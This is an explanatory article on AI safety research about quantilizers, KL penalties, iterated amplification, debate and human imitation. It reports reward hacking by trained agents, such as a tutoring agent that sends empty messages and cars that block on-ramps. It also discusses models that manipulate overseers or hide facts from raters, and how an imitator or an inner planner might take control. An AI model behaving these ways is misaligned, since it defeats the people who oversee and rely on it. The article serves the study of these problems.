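The guarantee limits expected harm without accounting for benefits that offset it. Suppose that half of traders' actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000, so the average hidden effect is zero. If the harmful half scores slightly better, a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ will choose only harmful actions, and its average hidden effect will be −1,000. This is consistent with the theorem, because the traders' expected harm, counted separately from the benefits, was 500 and has only doubled, but the benefits that offset it are gone. MIRI acknowledged that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

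Carey worked out which method has the best guarantee under other assumptions. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good but their harm has a known limit, either maximizing or imitating has a better guarantee than a quantilizer between the two. If they can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has any guarantee. The second case seems the most realistic for an AI that acts freely in the world, since an ordinary decision can have large and unforeseeable consequences. A quantilizer is better suited to narrow tasks where people can be fairly sure that any effects the score misses are harmful.

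### Long tasks and learned humans

Most useful tasks take many steps. If an agent quantilizes each of $T$ steps separately, each step can become $1/q$ times as likely as under the base distribution, and a whole sequence can become $(1/q)^T$ times as likely. With $q = 0.1$, a sequence of ten steps can become ten billion times as likely.

Taylor gave an example in which every step is harmless. A trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution gives each choice a probability of one half. Another computer records purchases as 0s and sales as 1s, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. If the trades encode a dangerous AI, the result is a disaster, even though no single trade was more than twice as likely as under the base distribution.

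The agent could avoid this by quantilizing over whole plans, which brings the factor back to $1/q$, but it would then gain much less. Suppose people name a random number between 0 and 1 in each of two rounds and score that number. An agent that quantilizes each round separately with $q = 1/8$ always names numbers above 0.875, which people do in both rounds only once in 64 attempts. An agent that quantilizes the pair chooses among pairs that total at least 1.5, which people reach once in 8 attempts. For a task with a thousand steps, the best tenth of human attempts may not be much better than the average attempt.

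Another difficulty is that developers would have to learn the base distribution from recordings, because nobody can write down the probability of everything a person might do. A very accurate predictor might assign nearly all the probability to one next action for a particular person, which leaves the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. A less accurate one spreads its probability over more actions, but some of them may be there only because the predictor lacks the information to rule them out. The guarantee then limits hidden harm relative to the predictor, which may be more dangerous than the person.

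A learned predictor may also fail to reproduce human skill. Suppose an AI can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not the way a person does, so that when it imitates a person filling in the grid, it solves only one puzzle in a million. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ built on this imitator will solve at most one in ten thousand. Solving puzzles reliably would require a $q$ of about one in a million, and the guarantee would then limit the expected hidden cost only to a million times the imitator's. This is the same as the block-stacking problem, and a quantilizer doesn't remove it. Christiano's game, in which the human adapts to the machine, might still be necessary to produce a usable base distribution.

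A quantilizer may also build, or turn itself into, an agent that optimizes without the same limits. A satisficer might build a maximizer to do its work, since that is a good enough way to reach almost any goal. MIRI replied that a quantilizer will avoid this if building a maximizer would be bizarre under the base distribution. That reply works better for a trader than for an agent that imitates AI researchers, since building powerful optimizers is an ordinary part of their job. *Embedded Agency* also points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep the same method when it improves itself or builds another agent.

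### Testing quantilizers

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a quantilizer for agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong, such as a robot that receives inflated rewards in the shower. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks at random among the states where it observed a high reward, goes there and stays. If the observed reward is correct in the great majority of these states, the agent will probably end up in one where it is correct. The base distribution is uniform over states and is unrelated to human behavior. The method also assumes that visiting every state is safe, which would not be true in a world where some mistakes are irreversible.

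Carey tested quantilizers with human demonstrations in three simple games. He treated each whole attempt at a game as one action, ranked the recorded attempts by a proxy score, and trained a network by behavioral cloning on the top fraction. He compared the results with plain imitation of all the recordings and with a reinforcement learner that maximized the proxy.

| Game and aim | Recorded attempts | Proxy score | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with plain imitation |
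|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley to the finish | 901 | How far right the car is | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper: make a one-legged robot travel forward | 3,835 | How far the robot leans forward | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at $q = 0.01$, little different at larger $q$ |
| Video Pinball: score points without trapping the ball | 380 | Points in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

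The quantilizers beat the maximizer in all three games, but they clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, and that comparison matters more for deciding whether to quantilize. This is the opposite of what the theory suggests, because its guarantee applies only in Video Pinball, the one game where the hidden part of the score can only subtract.

Carey noted that the guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, while his networks only approximated one from a limited sample. The amount of data may explain part of the pattern, since the top 1 percent of attempts is about 38 recordings in Hopper but only 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball, which is very little to train a network on. If so, lowering $q$ has a practical drawback that the theorem doesn't account for, because it means discarding more of the human data.

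### The KL penalty

Developers of language models often use a close relative of the quantilizer. They begin with a model trained to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to raise its score from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. The reward model is a proxy, so developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the tuned one, the tuned model should maximize

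$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence runs from the tuned model to the starting model, so it is infinite if the tuned model ever does something that the starting model would never do.

Researchers were already using this penalty in 2017 to tune networks that generate sequences, and others used similar penalties to keep reinforcement learning stable. The penalty did not come from Taylor's work, but the two methods have the same structure: a trusted model of human behavior, a score that people don't fully trust, and a limit on how far the score can move the system away from that model.

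The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in an appendix:

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{R(a)/\beta}$$

The tuned model multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the starting model as a prior belief about what text should look like and the reward as evidence that updates it. On this view, training aims for a particular distribution of answers rather than the single answer with the highest reward.

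A family of measures called Rényi divergences connects this method to quantilizers. For a number $\alpha$ greater than 0,

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\log \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right]$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio. An agent that maximizes its score minus a multiple of that logarithm is a quantilizer for some $q$.

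The difference between an average and a maximum can be large, as the invented trader shows. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 20$, the best policy crashes the market in 1.3 percent of decisions, about 129 times as often as a human, and its average value is −8.9. Its KL divergence from the human is only 0.056. The quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ has a much larger divergence of 2.3 but crashes the market in only 0.1 percent of decisions. In this example, no value of $\beta$ does better than plain imitation.

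The two methods differ most when one score is an extreme outlier, as in this example. A quantilizer uses the score only to rank actions, so it would behave the same way whether a crash scored 9 or a million. The KL method multiplies the probability of a crash by $e^{100/\beta}$, a factor that grows exponentially with the score.

### When the trusted model is itself a prediction

The KL penalty has another weakness, even if the reward has no outliers. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines the case where the starting model is only a learned prediction of what trusted humans would do. Michael Cohen, who had defended imitation on LessWrong in 2019, argued with his co-authors that an imitator is less safe when used to restrain a maximizer than when used alone.

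An agent can be close in KL divergence to an imitator, and the human close to that same imitator, without the agent being close to the human. Suppose a human never takes some action, an imitator gives it a 1 percent chance, and the tuned agent behaves exactly like the imitator. The human's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01, and the agent's divergence from the imitator is zero. But the agent's divergence from the human is infinite, because the agent sometimes does something the human never does. Safety depends on this last divergence, whereas training the imitator reduces the first and the penalty reduces the second.

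Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator and what happens after some event $E$ that has never occurred before. The imitator considers every computer program that might describe how the human behaves, starts by giving shorter programs more weight, and shifts weight towards programs that predict the human well.

The proof pairs each program that describes the human with another that predicts the same behavior until $E$ happens, then predicts that the human will switch to maximizing the agent's reward. The second program is longer by $\Delta$ bits, roughly the length of code needed to describe the reward, recognize the event and search for a good policy. Its starting weight is therefore at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the first. The two programs make identical predictions before $E$ happens, so no amount of earlier data can favor one over the other. When $E$ happens, the imitator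 still gives the switch a probability of about $2^{-\Delta}$ or more.

The tuned agent can exploit that small probability by always making the switch. Most of the resulting divergence from the imitator comes at the beginning, because once the agent has started to maximize, the imitator predicts that it will continue. The total divergence over the agent's whole future stays below a bound proportional to $\Delta$, even if no human in the training data would ever behave this way. If the reward is simple to describe and $\Delta$ is small, only a tight limit on total divergence would rule the policy out.

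More data helps surprisingly little. As data accumulates, more of the simple events have already happened, so unprecedented events are more complicated, which adds to $\Delta$. But Cohen and his co-authors proved that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

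No real system is an ideal Bayesian, so the researchers also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation, with Mixtral playing the student. The agent received reward when a separate program classified the student's replies as positive in tone. Its KL divergence from Mixtral was limited to a total of either 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. A nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and a quantilizer with a divergence of 10 nats has a $q$ of about 1 in 22,000.

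With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student's replies were then empty too, and each counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit more empty replies into the conversation. It used most of its budget on the first few empty messages, after which Mixtral assigned a high probability to more of them. With 10 nats, the agent sent empty messages only part of the time. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the untuned teacher above the 20-nat agent in 89 percent of cases and above the 10-nat agent in 85 percent.

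Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the agent diverged from real human behavior by more than the 10 nats it was allowed to diverge from Mixtral. Longer conversations with the same total budget did not weaken the effect, and with a budget of 20 nats they made empty replies more frequent. The researchers therefore advised developers to track the total divergence instead of the average per word.

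The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behavior, and the agent exploited Mixtral's tendency to continue a simple pattern, which is consistent with the argument. But the theorem also relies on reward-maximizing behavior being simple because it maximizes reward, and silence is simple for other reasons. A teacher that stops talking is also very different from an AI that seizes control of its own reward.

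The same weakness affects a quantilizer with a learned base distribution, though less at moderate values of $q$. With $q = 0.1$, the quantilizer can raise the imitator's small probability of an inhuman action at most tenfold. The danger is greater when the agent is useful only at a very small $q$.

Cohen and his co-authors proposed using the cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* instead. This imitator asks a human for help when unsure, and gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible description of the human gives it. If the true description is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does. Any policy close to this imitator is then at least as close to the human. The new rule forbids any action the human might never take, whereas the original allows such an action if the imitator can't rule it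 out. Nobody has a practical way to train such an imitator at the scale of a language model.

### Extreme errors in the reward

Even with a perfect starting model, the KL penalty would be unreliable if the reward could be wrong by enormous amounts. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true value plus an error, and examines how often the error is extreme. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth and stock-market returns are familiar examples.

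They proved that if the error is heavy-tailed and the true value isn't, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model. These policies behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally produce something with an extremely high score. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A policy can add 10 to its average reward by producing errors above 1,000 one percent of the time, which gives it a divergence of about 0.15 nats from the starting model. It can get the same gain by producing errors above a million once in 100,000 attempts, which reduces the divergence to about 0.0003 nats and hardly changes the true value of its behavior.

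A quantilizer does not completely avoid this problem. Drawing from the top fraction is the same as drawing from the base distribution conditioned on the score exceeding some threshold, a case Kwa and colleagues also analyzed. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, a very high threshold selects almost entirely for error, and the average true value falls back to that of the base distribution. If the error is independent and light-tailed, both methods can work very well.

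Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models and found little sign of them. In one test, a search algorithm found text with an unusually high reward. A policy that produced this text 1 percent of the time would diverge from the starting model by about 13 nats and gain only 0.026 in reward, which is a very inefficient way to exploit the reward model. These results make the worst case unlikely for those models. Other researchers have found that too much optimization harms language models anyway, which suggests that errors in the reward are not independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the KL penalty alone can't explain why tuning with human feedback has worked as well as it has.

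### Penalizing where an agent ends up

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, changed the penalty in two ways. Their premise is that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true goal under ordinary behavior. In a traffic simulation, for example, a high average speed usually means short journeys. But self-driving cars trained to maximize average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway moving while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy until the true reward is lower than under the base policy.

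Their theorem gives a lower limit on how much the true reward improves. With all rewards in units of their standard deviation under the base policy, and $r$ for the correlation between proxy and true reward, it says

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\chi^2$, the chi-squared divergence, is the average ratio of the new probability to the old, minus 1. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, so it grows much more slowly when the agent does something the base policy almost never does. The chi-squared divergence corresponds to the Rényi divergence with $\alpha = 2$, which puts it between the KL penalty and the quantilizer.

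The other change is to measure the divergence over the situations the agent reaches as well as the actions it chooses in them. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step pushed patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that, in general, almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement. This is because small changes at every step can add up to a very different outcome, much as they can when an agent quantilizes each step separately.

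They compared the penalties in several simulations and in tuning a chatbot. The figures are true reward, where higher is better, for the best strength of each penalty:

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Insulin (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
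| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

Every penalty prevented the disasters that occurred without one. The usual KL penalty barely improved on the base policy in the pandemic task and did slightly worse than the base policy in the insulin task, while the new penalty helped in both. For the chatbot, the difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between training runs. Penalizing situations makes no difference for a chatbot that gives a single answer, because its answer is the whole outcome. Doing so should matter more for language models that act over many steps.

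The strength of the penalty is still hard to choose, because the theorem sets it from the correlation $r$, which designers can estimate only if they can measure the true reward, at least under ordinary behavior. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition and applies robust optimization, a family of methods that optimize for the worst case. Taylor's original theorem also covered the worst case, because it allowed the hidden cost to fall on whichever actions the agent made more likely.

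## Imitating humans who have copies of the imitator to help them

A system that stays close to what people do can't go far beyond what people can do. Quantilizers and KL penalties get more out of such a system by loosening the imitation, which makes it somewhat less safe. Christiano wanted to keep the imitation and make the person being imitated more capable, by giving them copies of the imitator as AI assistants. He called this amplification.

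### A tree of people asking each other questions

In January 2016 Christiano imagined that Hugh, his usual overseer, has a machine that answers questions. It answers each one exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to consult. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano named the arrangement HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and credited Yudkowsky with proposing a recursive acronym. If $\text{Hugh}(Q, M)$ is the answer Hugh gives to question $Q$ with the help of a machine $M$, then

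$$\text{HCH}(Q) = \text{Hugh}(Q, \text{HCH})$$

A finite version needs a level at which people answer without help. Suppose each person spends an hour on a question and asks five sub-questions, and the tree stops four levels below Hugh. The person-hours behind his answer are

$$1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781$$

That is about four and a half months of full-time work. One more level would bring the total to 3,906 hours. If everyone asks all five sub-questions at once and the copies work in parallel, Hugh could have his answer in about five hours. Nobody in the tree works for more than an hour or sees more than one question and the answers to five others.

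*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. The person at the top asks which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. The person who gets the cost question asks about construction, maintenance, disruption to the city, and how to weigh costs now against costs later. The person who gets the construction question looks for comparable projects. At each level, somebody combines the answers from below and passes the result up. Combining them takes value judgments, such as which risks are acceptable, and in HCH those judgments are always Hugh's.

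Christiano thought HCH had plenty of problems but was the best way he knew to define a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely. He also thought that if Hugh is very guarded about what he will do with the answers he receives, the tree is more likely to reflect his interests but less able to solve hard problems.

Nobody can build a perfect HCH, but a developer could approximate it with a predictor that forecasts what a person would say after consulting that same predictor. Alternatively, a reinforcement learner could look for the answer that such a person would rate highest. In 2016, Christiano suspected that the predictor would waste some of the underlying system's ability and that the reinforcement learner probably wouldn't.

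### The training loop

Iterated amplification is a way to train a network towards HCH without ever assembling the tree. It begins with a weak agent $A_0$ and a person $H$. *Amplify* means that $H$ answers questions with several copies of the current agent as assistants, which is slow. *Distill* means training one fast agent to do what that whole group does. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the method, defines each new agent as

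$$A_{n+1} = \text{Distill}(\text{Amplify}(H, A_n))$$

The assistants are useless in the first round, so $A_1$ learns to answer only what $H$ can answer alone. If each person asks five sub-questions, $A_2$ imitates a tree of 6 people, $A_3$ a tree of 31, $A_4$ a tree of 156 and $A_5$ a tree of 781, while $H$ never manages more than five assistants.

OpenAI compared the loop with expert iteration, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo Zero. In AlphaGo Zero, a network suggests moves, a search built on those suggestions finds better ones, and the network is trained to predict what the search found. Go's rules determine who won, but iterated amplification has no outside score, so the goal has to come from how $H$ splits questions and combines answers.

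The argument for safety is an induction. The starting agent must be harmless. In each round, a person and their trustworthy assistants must together be more capable than one assistant and still do what the person wants. Training must then produce an agent that is also trustworthy, including in rare situations that the training data doesn't cover. The agent keeps improving only if training loses less capability than the group gained by working together. A failure in any round can spread, because that round's agents advise the person in the next. If each round had an independent 99 percent chance of preserving safety, the chance of preserving it through twenty rounds would be about 82 percent.

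A reader of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) thought the hardest challenge was making the distillation step safe. An observer could in principle follow the group's reasoning question by question. The trained network does not keep that structure and, as Christiano and colleagues point out, will generally reach its answers some other way.

### Yudkowsky's challenges

Yudkowsky liked the starting point because an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, which isn't true of a machine that learns to win the person's approval. In March 2018 he set out his doubts about the rest, and Christiano added replies.

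Yudkowsky's example of how ordinary training goes wrong is a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. Anyone can test whether the program solves the cube, but it is much harder to establish that it does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to transmit cellphone signals. He called this the "X-and-only-X" problem. Exact imitation of a human programmer avoids it, because the result has only the properties that the programmer's own work would have.

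He thought the kind of error determines how fast this protection disappears as the copy gets worse. A copy that behaved exactly like Christiano but with an IQ 5 points lower would probably still be safe. A copy that merely passed for human could hide anything that people can't detect, "which covers an enormous amount of lethal territory". Christiano replied that perfect imitation was implausible and that he wasn't relying on it. He hoped to have a smarter overseer examine the weaker agent's reasoning for hidden side effects, and to search separately for situations in which the agent might behave badly. Both problems were unsolved, and he said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed.

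Yudkowsky also argued that exact imitation would be very demanding. It is harder to build a Go program that a scholar can't tell from Shusaku, a great nineteenth-century Japanese player, than to build one that beats him. A machine would already need to be dangerously powerful to copy even a person with an IQ of 90 for a day, well enough that the copies stay sensible and decent inside a strange bureaucracy. Its builders would need some other way to trust it. Yudkowsky estimated that ruling out a single bad predictor by testing against real people would take 14 million samples, each a full day of somebody's thinking. Christiano guessed that better mathematics could reduce this to a small fixed number. He agreed that a method a million times slower than its rivals would be useless, and thought that even a tenfold slowdown was almost hopeless.

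Perfect copies of good people might still form a bad system. Yudkowsky borrowed the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces Chinese replies by following written rules. The room as a whole may understand Chinese, but the person inside can't use that understanding to order the food they like. Yudkowsky called Christiano's tree a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". If none of the people in it understand the overall plan, their good character can't influence it.

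Yudkowsky asked how such a tree could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that depends on calculus. Each worker lives for one day, starts out with arithmetic and can learn algebra in that time. He didn't see how they could succeed without mechanically carrying out the steps of some other intelligence that none of them understood. He thought that intelligence would not inherit their values, and he expected it to manipulate them if it searched for whatever they approved of.

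Christiano answered that he had never assumed that good parts make a good whole. He thought particular optimization pressures make systems dangerous, so he wanted to start with agents free of those pressures, combine them in ways that made them more capable without introducing the pressures, and repeat. He accepted that well-meaning agents can together carry out a dangerous search, and that amplification can't do better than letting one person think for as long as they like. He believed people would eventually reach good enough answers, even if each had only a short time. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far people can divide up thinking, and he hoped simple experiments would settle it.

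These replies give imitation a smaller role than it had in the original idea. An exact copy of a person is safe because the person is safe, but when the copies are poor, safety depends on overseers who can recognize dangerous reasoning. Developers would need such overseers for almost any other kind of AI as well.

### Five toy problems

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop later in 2018 on five small mathematical problems, with a hand-written program in place of the person:

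| Problem | What the network had to answer | Times it consulted the program |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffling of 64 items | Where an item ends up after up to 63 shuffles | 7,000 |
| Variables defined in terms of one another | The value of one variable | 6,000 |
| A table of values for six-digit binary codes | The total for all codes that fit a pattern | 10,000 |
| A map of 64 points joined by one-way links | The shortest distance between two points | 24,000 |
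| Separate clusters of points, with one labeled point in each | The label of the cluster that contains a given point | 20,000 |

For the shuffling problem, the program split a question about where an item would be after 20 shuffles into two questions, first where it would be after ten, then where an item in that position would go after ten more. Once the network could answer questions about ten shuffles, the program could combine the network's answers into training examples for 20. The program got guaranteed correct answers only to the simplest questions, such as where one shuffle sends one item. A second network learned to imitate how the program split questions and combined answers, so the researchers did not have to consult the program every time.

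The main network learned to solve all five problems. It needed at most modestly more training steps than a network trained directly on correct answers, and about twice as much computation per question. But direct training used tens of millions of correct answers, while the loop called the program at most 24,000 times. If a person replaced the program, showing how to split questions would be much less work than supplying enough correct answers.

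The experiment shows that a network can learn steadily from a target that depends on the network itself. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't test whether people can split up interesting questions, since the researchers chose problems that a short program could split. It doesn't test safety either, because shuffling involves no values that the network could lose.

Christiano and colleagues argued that, for real problems, a group of ten copies is worth learning from even if it does only 10 percent better than one copy. The copies can also work one after another, and they don't have the office politics of a human team. But a small gain can be lost when the network learns to imitate the group. In the shuffling experiment, the network was always less accurate than the group.

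### Ought's tests with people

Ought, a nonprofit research organization, studied whether people can solve hard problems by splitting them into small pieces, an idea it called factored cognition. In late 2018 it ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organizations. In most sessions, the group answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and each person usually had 90 seconds for one piece. Ought (2018) reported that questions one person could answer in 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one or two hours, so the groups finished only a few.

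In a separate experiment, participants took turns on programming puzzles, each working for ten minutes and leaving notes for the next person. After 281 turns on 40 puzzles, they had solved 4. Some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone, so the failures are weak evidence about whether splitting the work is effective. Overall, factored cognition seemed to Ought "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

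The overhead came partly from testing without AI. In iterated amplification, a trained network replaces each branch below the person, but Ought's participants had to work through the branches themselves. Ought later let some participants see all the background and answer the less informative sub-questions directly.

In March 2019 Ought switched from having people split up a task to having them split up the evaluation of an answer. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a judge who must choose between two answers to a question about a music review but may read no more than 650 characters. Two experts have read the whole review, and one is honest while the other tries to get the judge to accept a wrong answer. The judge may ask them up to six questions, each of which starts a new contest with a different judge. One tree of these contests ran for more than two months and involved 42 sub-questions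 and 195 assignments to 22 people, but didn't reach a decision. Ought said it hadn't yet shown that the method worked reliably.

It then tried something simpler. An expert read a film review, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and built a short argument for the claim out of sub-claims and quotations. Another expert picked quotations to undermine the argument. Each judge saw only one step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed. For 49 arguments, Ought (2020) reported these results:

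| What the argument contained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% |
| The claim, sub-claims and quotations | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored about 51 percent. The real improvement is probably smaller than the table suggests, because Ought chose the pass mark for each row after seeing the data. With one plausible alternative pass mark, the longest arguments scored 59 percent. The pass mark that produced the 69 percent score was very cautious, accepting 1 of 25 false claims but only 10 of 24 true ones.

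Some errors occurred because short quotations couldn't capture the relevant evidence. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as a comment on immature adults. Clues to their real age were scattered through the review, so no short quotation could correct the mistake, but a person who read the whole page would have had little trouble. This is a small example of Yudkowsky's worry that dividing a task into pieces may lose an understanding that the whole task requires.

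Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, which matters more as trees grow. If every answer in the 781-person tree were 99.9 percent reliable, mistakes were independent, and any one of them ruined the result, Hugh's answer would be right only about 46 percent of the time. To address this, Ought gave each step to several people and combined their judgments, which multiplies the work again.

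The alignment writer Wei Dai replied to Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) that the results didn't seem very conclusive, and asked whether Ought had published anything since. The experiments were too small to settle the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano. They also involved understanding a page about a film, which is much easier than inventing calculus starting from arithmetic.

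### From imitation to approval

Ought's switch to evaluation was part of a wider change. Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (iterated distillation and amplification), from 2019, notes that summaries usually described distillation as supervised learning. By then, Christiano and others working on the method usually had reinforcement learning in mind. In this version, the network learns to give answers that the amplified person rates highly, as an approval-directed agent does, rather than copying that person's answers.

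Dai understood Christiano's main reason to be a problem much like that of the block-stacking robot. After enough rounds, the amplified person may be able to do things that the network can't, and the network's closest imitation may be useless. Ought made the related point that an evaluation shows which of two imperfect attempts is better, while a demonstration shows only the right behavior.

Ought had practical reasons too. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku puzzle. If an expert or a network can already give good answers, there is little point in reconstructing them from thousands of fragments. Christiano went further in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, saying that imitating people was not an especially good strategy even for tasks people can do.

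Dai suggested keeping imitation and having the amplified person work at the network's level, as a teacher does with a child. The person would make the lessons harder until the network stopped learning well, then make them easier and try another way. This resembles Christiano's own game of meeting halfway. William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, also leaned towards imitation wherever feasible but thought some tasks might be much easier with ratings.

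Training for approval instead of imitation brought back the search for high scores that imitation avoids. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares what the two versions would approach with unlimited data, model size and training. The imitating version approaches HCH, which consists entirely of people, while the approval version approaches a tree in which people alternate with models, each trained to win the approval of a person who relies on an earlier model. Any of these models might win approval with a convincing but wrong argument. The training can also reward a model for hiding facts from the person rating it, or for making its own workings harder to inspect. Because the model isn't limited to imitating people, it could also find good ideas that no person would have had.

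Hubinger noted that one way to recover HCH is for the person to decide on an answer before seeing the model's, then rate the model by how close it came. But this again trains the model to imitate the person.

### Debate and scalable oversight

Debate is a related method that never relied on imitation. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to compete in front of a human judge. The systems take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. In amplification, an independent copy answers each sub-question, while in debate the answers come from opponents who each defend a side. The hope is that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone can recognize it when an opponent points it out.

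By 2021 Christiano spoke of amplification and debate as techniques he had worked on in the past. He told AXRP about an assistant that, after sending a hundred billion emails, may predict much better than its user which email will please a friend. The user can judge more accurately after reading the friend's reply, or by looking back at the friendship three years later, but each delay gives the assistant more opportunity to manipulate what the user sees. He was then working mainly on how to get a network to report what it has learned when it represents the world in concepts that people don't use. Ought had moved on to Elicit, an AI research assistant, and by 2022 Ought was using language models to break reasoning into steps that are easier to check.

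Researchers now call these methods scalable oversight, meaning ways of helping people supervise AI whose work they couldn't judge alone. Google DeepMind's 2025 MONA experiments belong to this line of work. In the variant closest to amplification, the overseer consulted a copy of the model, but reward hacking returned because the overseer judged by results. With an overseer that learned from examples, Heath's 2026 agent stopped reward hacking but seldom did the task as intended, perhaps because it had so little training.

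## Whether a very good imitator could still be dangerous

Researchers working on amplification were turning from imitation to approval when Michael Cohen published *Just Imitate Humans?* in 2019. He suggested freezing his typing program once it imitated its group of people well enough, then running a great many copies much faster than human thought. Cohen hoped that enough copies could police the world and stop anyone from building a dangerous AGI, and he thought the plan seemed "pretty safe".

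One reader doubted that such copies could arrive before a dangerous AGI did. Another worry was that people themselves may not be safe in extreme circumstances, such as policing the world at many times human speed. In November 2025 Cohen and Hutter published a fuller defense of imitation in *AI Magazine*.

### Whether people won't take over or can't

Cohen and Hutter's argument relies partly on the fact that no human has ever taken total control of humanity. When their preprint appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2024, one reader objected that nobody has taken control because nobody has been able to. The reader guessed that at least one person in ten would take ten trillion dollars without broad consent if they could keep it and spend it. A defender replied that people usually gain power gradually, so a good imitator would avoid gaining it suddenly. The defender added that people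 who want power in order to be praised need somebody left to praise them.

The objection weakens only the part of the argument that relies on the lack of successful takeovers, which is poor evidence about what a copy would do with more speed and more helpers than any person has had. Cohen and Hutter also argue that very few people with total control would accept human extinction, and the objection doesn't affect that claim. Their case that a copy wouldn't cause extinction is therefore stronger than their case that it wouldn't set up a dictatorship.

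They think it makes any contrary conclusion surprising enough that its supporters should justify every step. They reconstruct and answer six arguments for such a conclusion. Most of these arguments involve a process inside the imitator that takes over its behavior.

### Learning to plan before learning human limits

The AI researcher David Krueger argued in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that a competent imitator might contain a dangerous planner:

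1. People's decisions come partly from planning. A flexible model that favors simple explanations should therefore learn something close to a planning process when developers train it on those decisions.
2. It probably won't learn exactly the process that people use.
3. It may therefore plan towards goals that people don't share, and such a planner is likely to have dangerous instrumental goals.

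In Krueger's example, a person plans only a limited number of steps ahead, and the AI learns to plan the same way but without the limit. He thought most reasonable ways of measuring simplicity would favor the more powerful planner. He was unsure how much this mattered, since the errors might be harmless and developers might be able to rule out models that plan.

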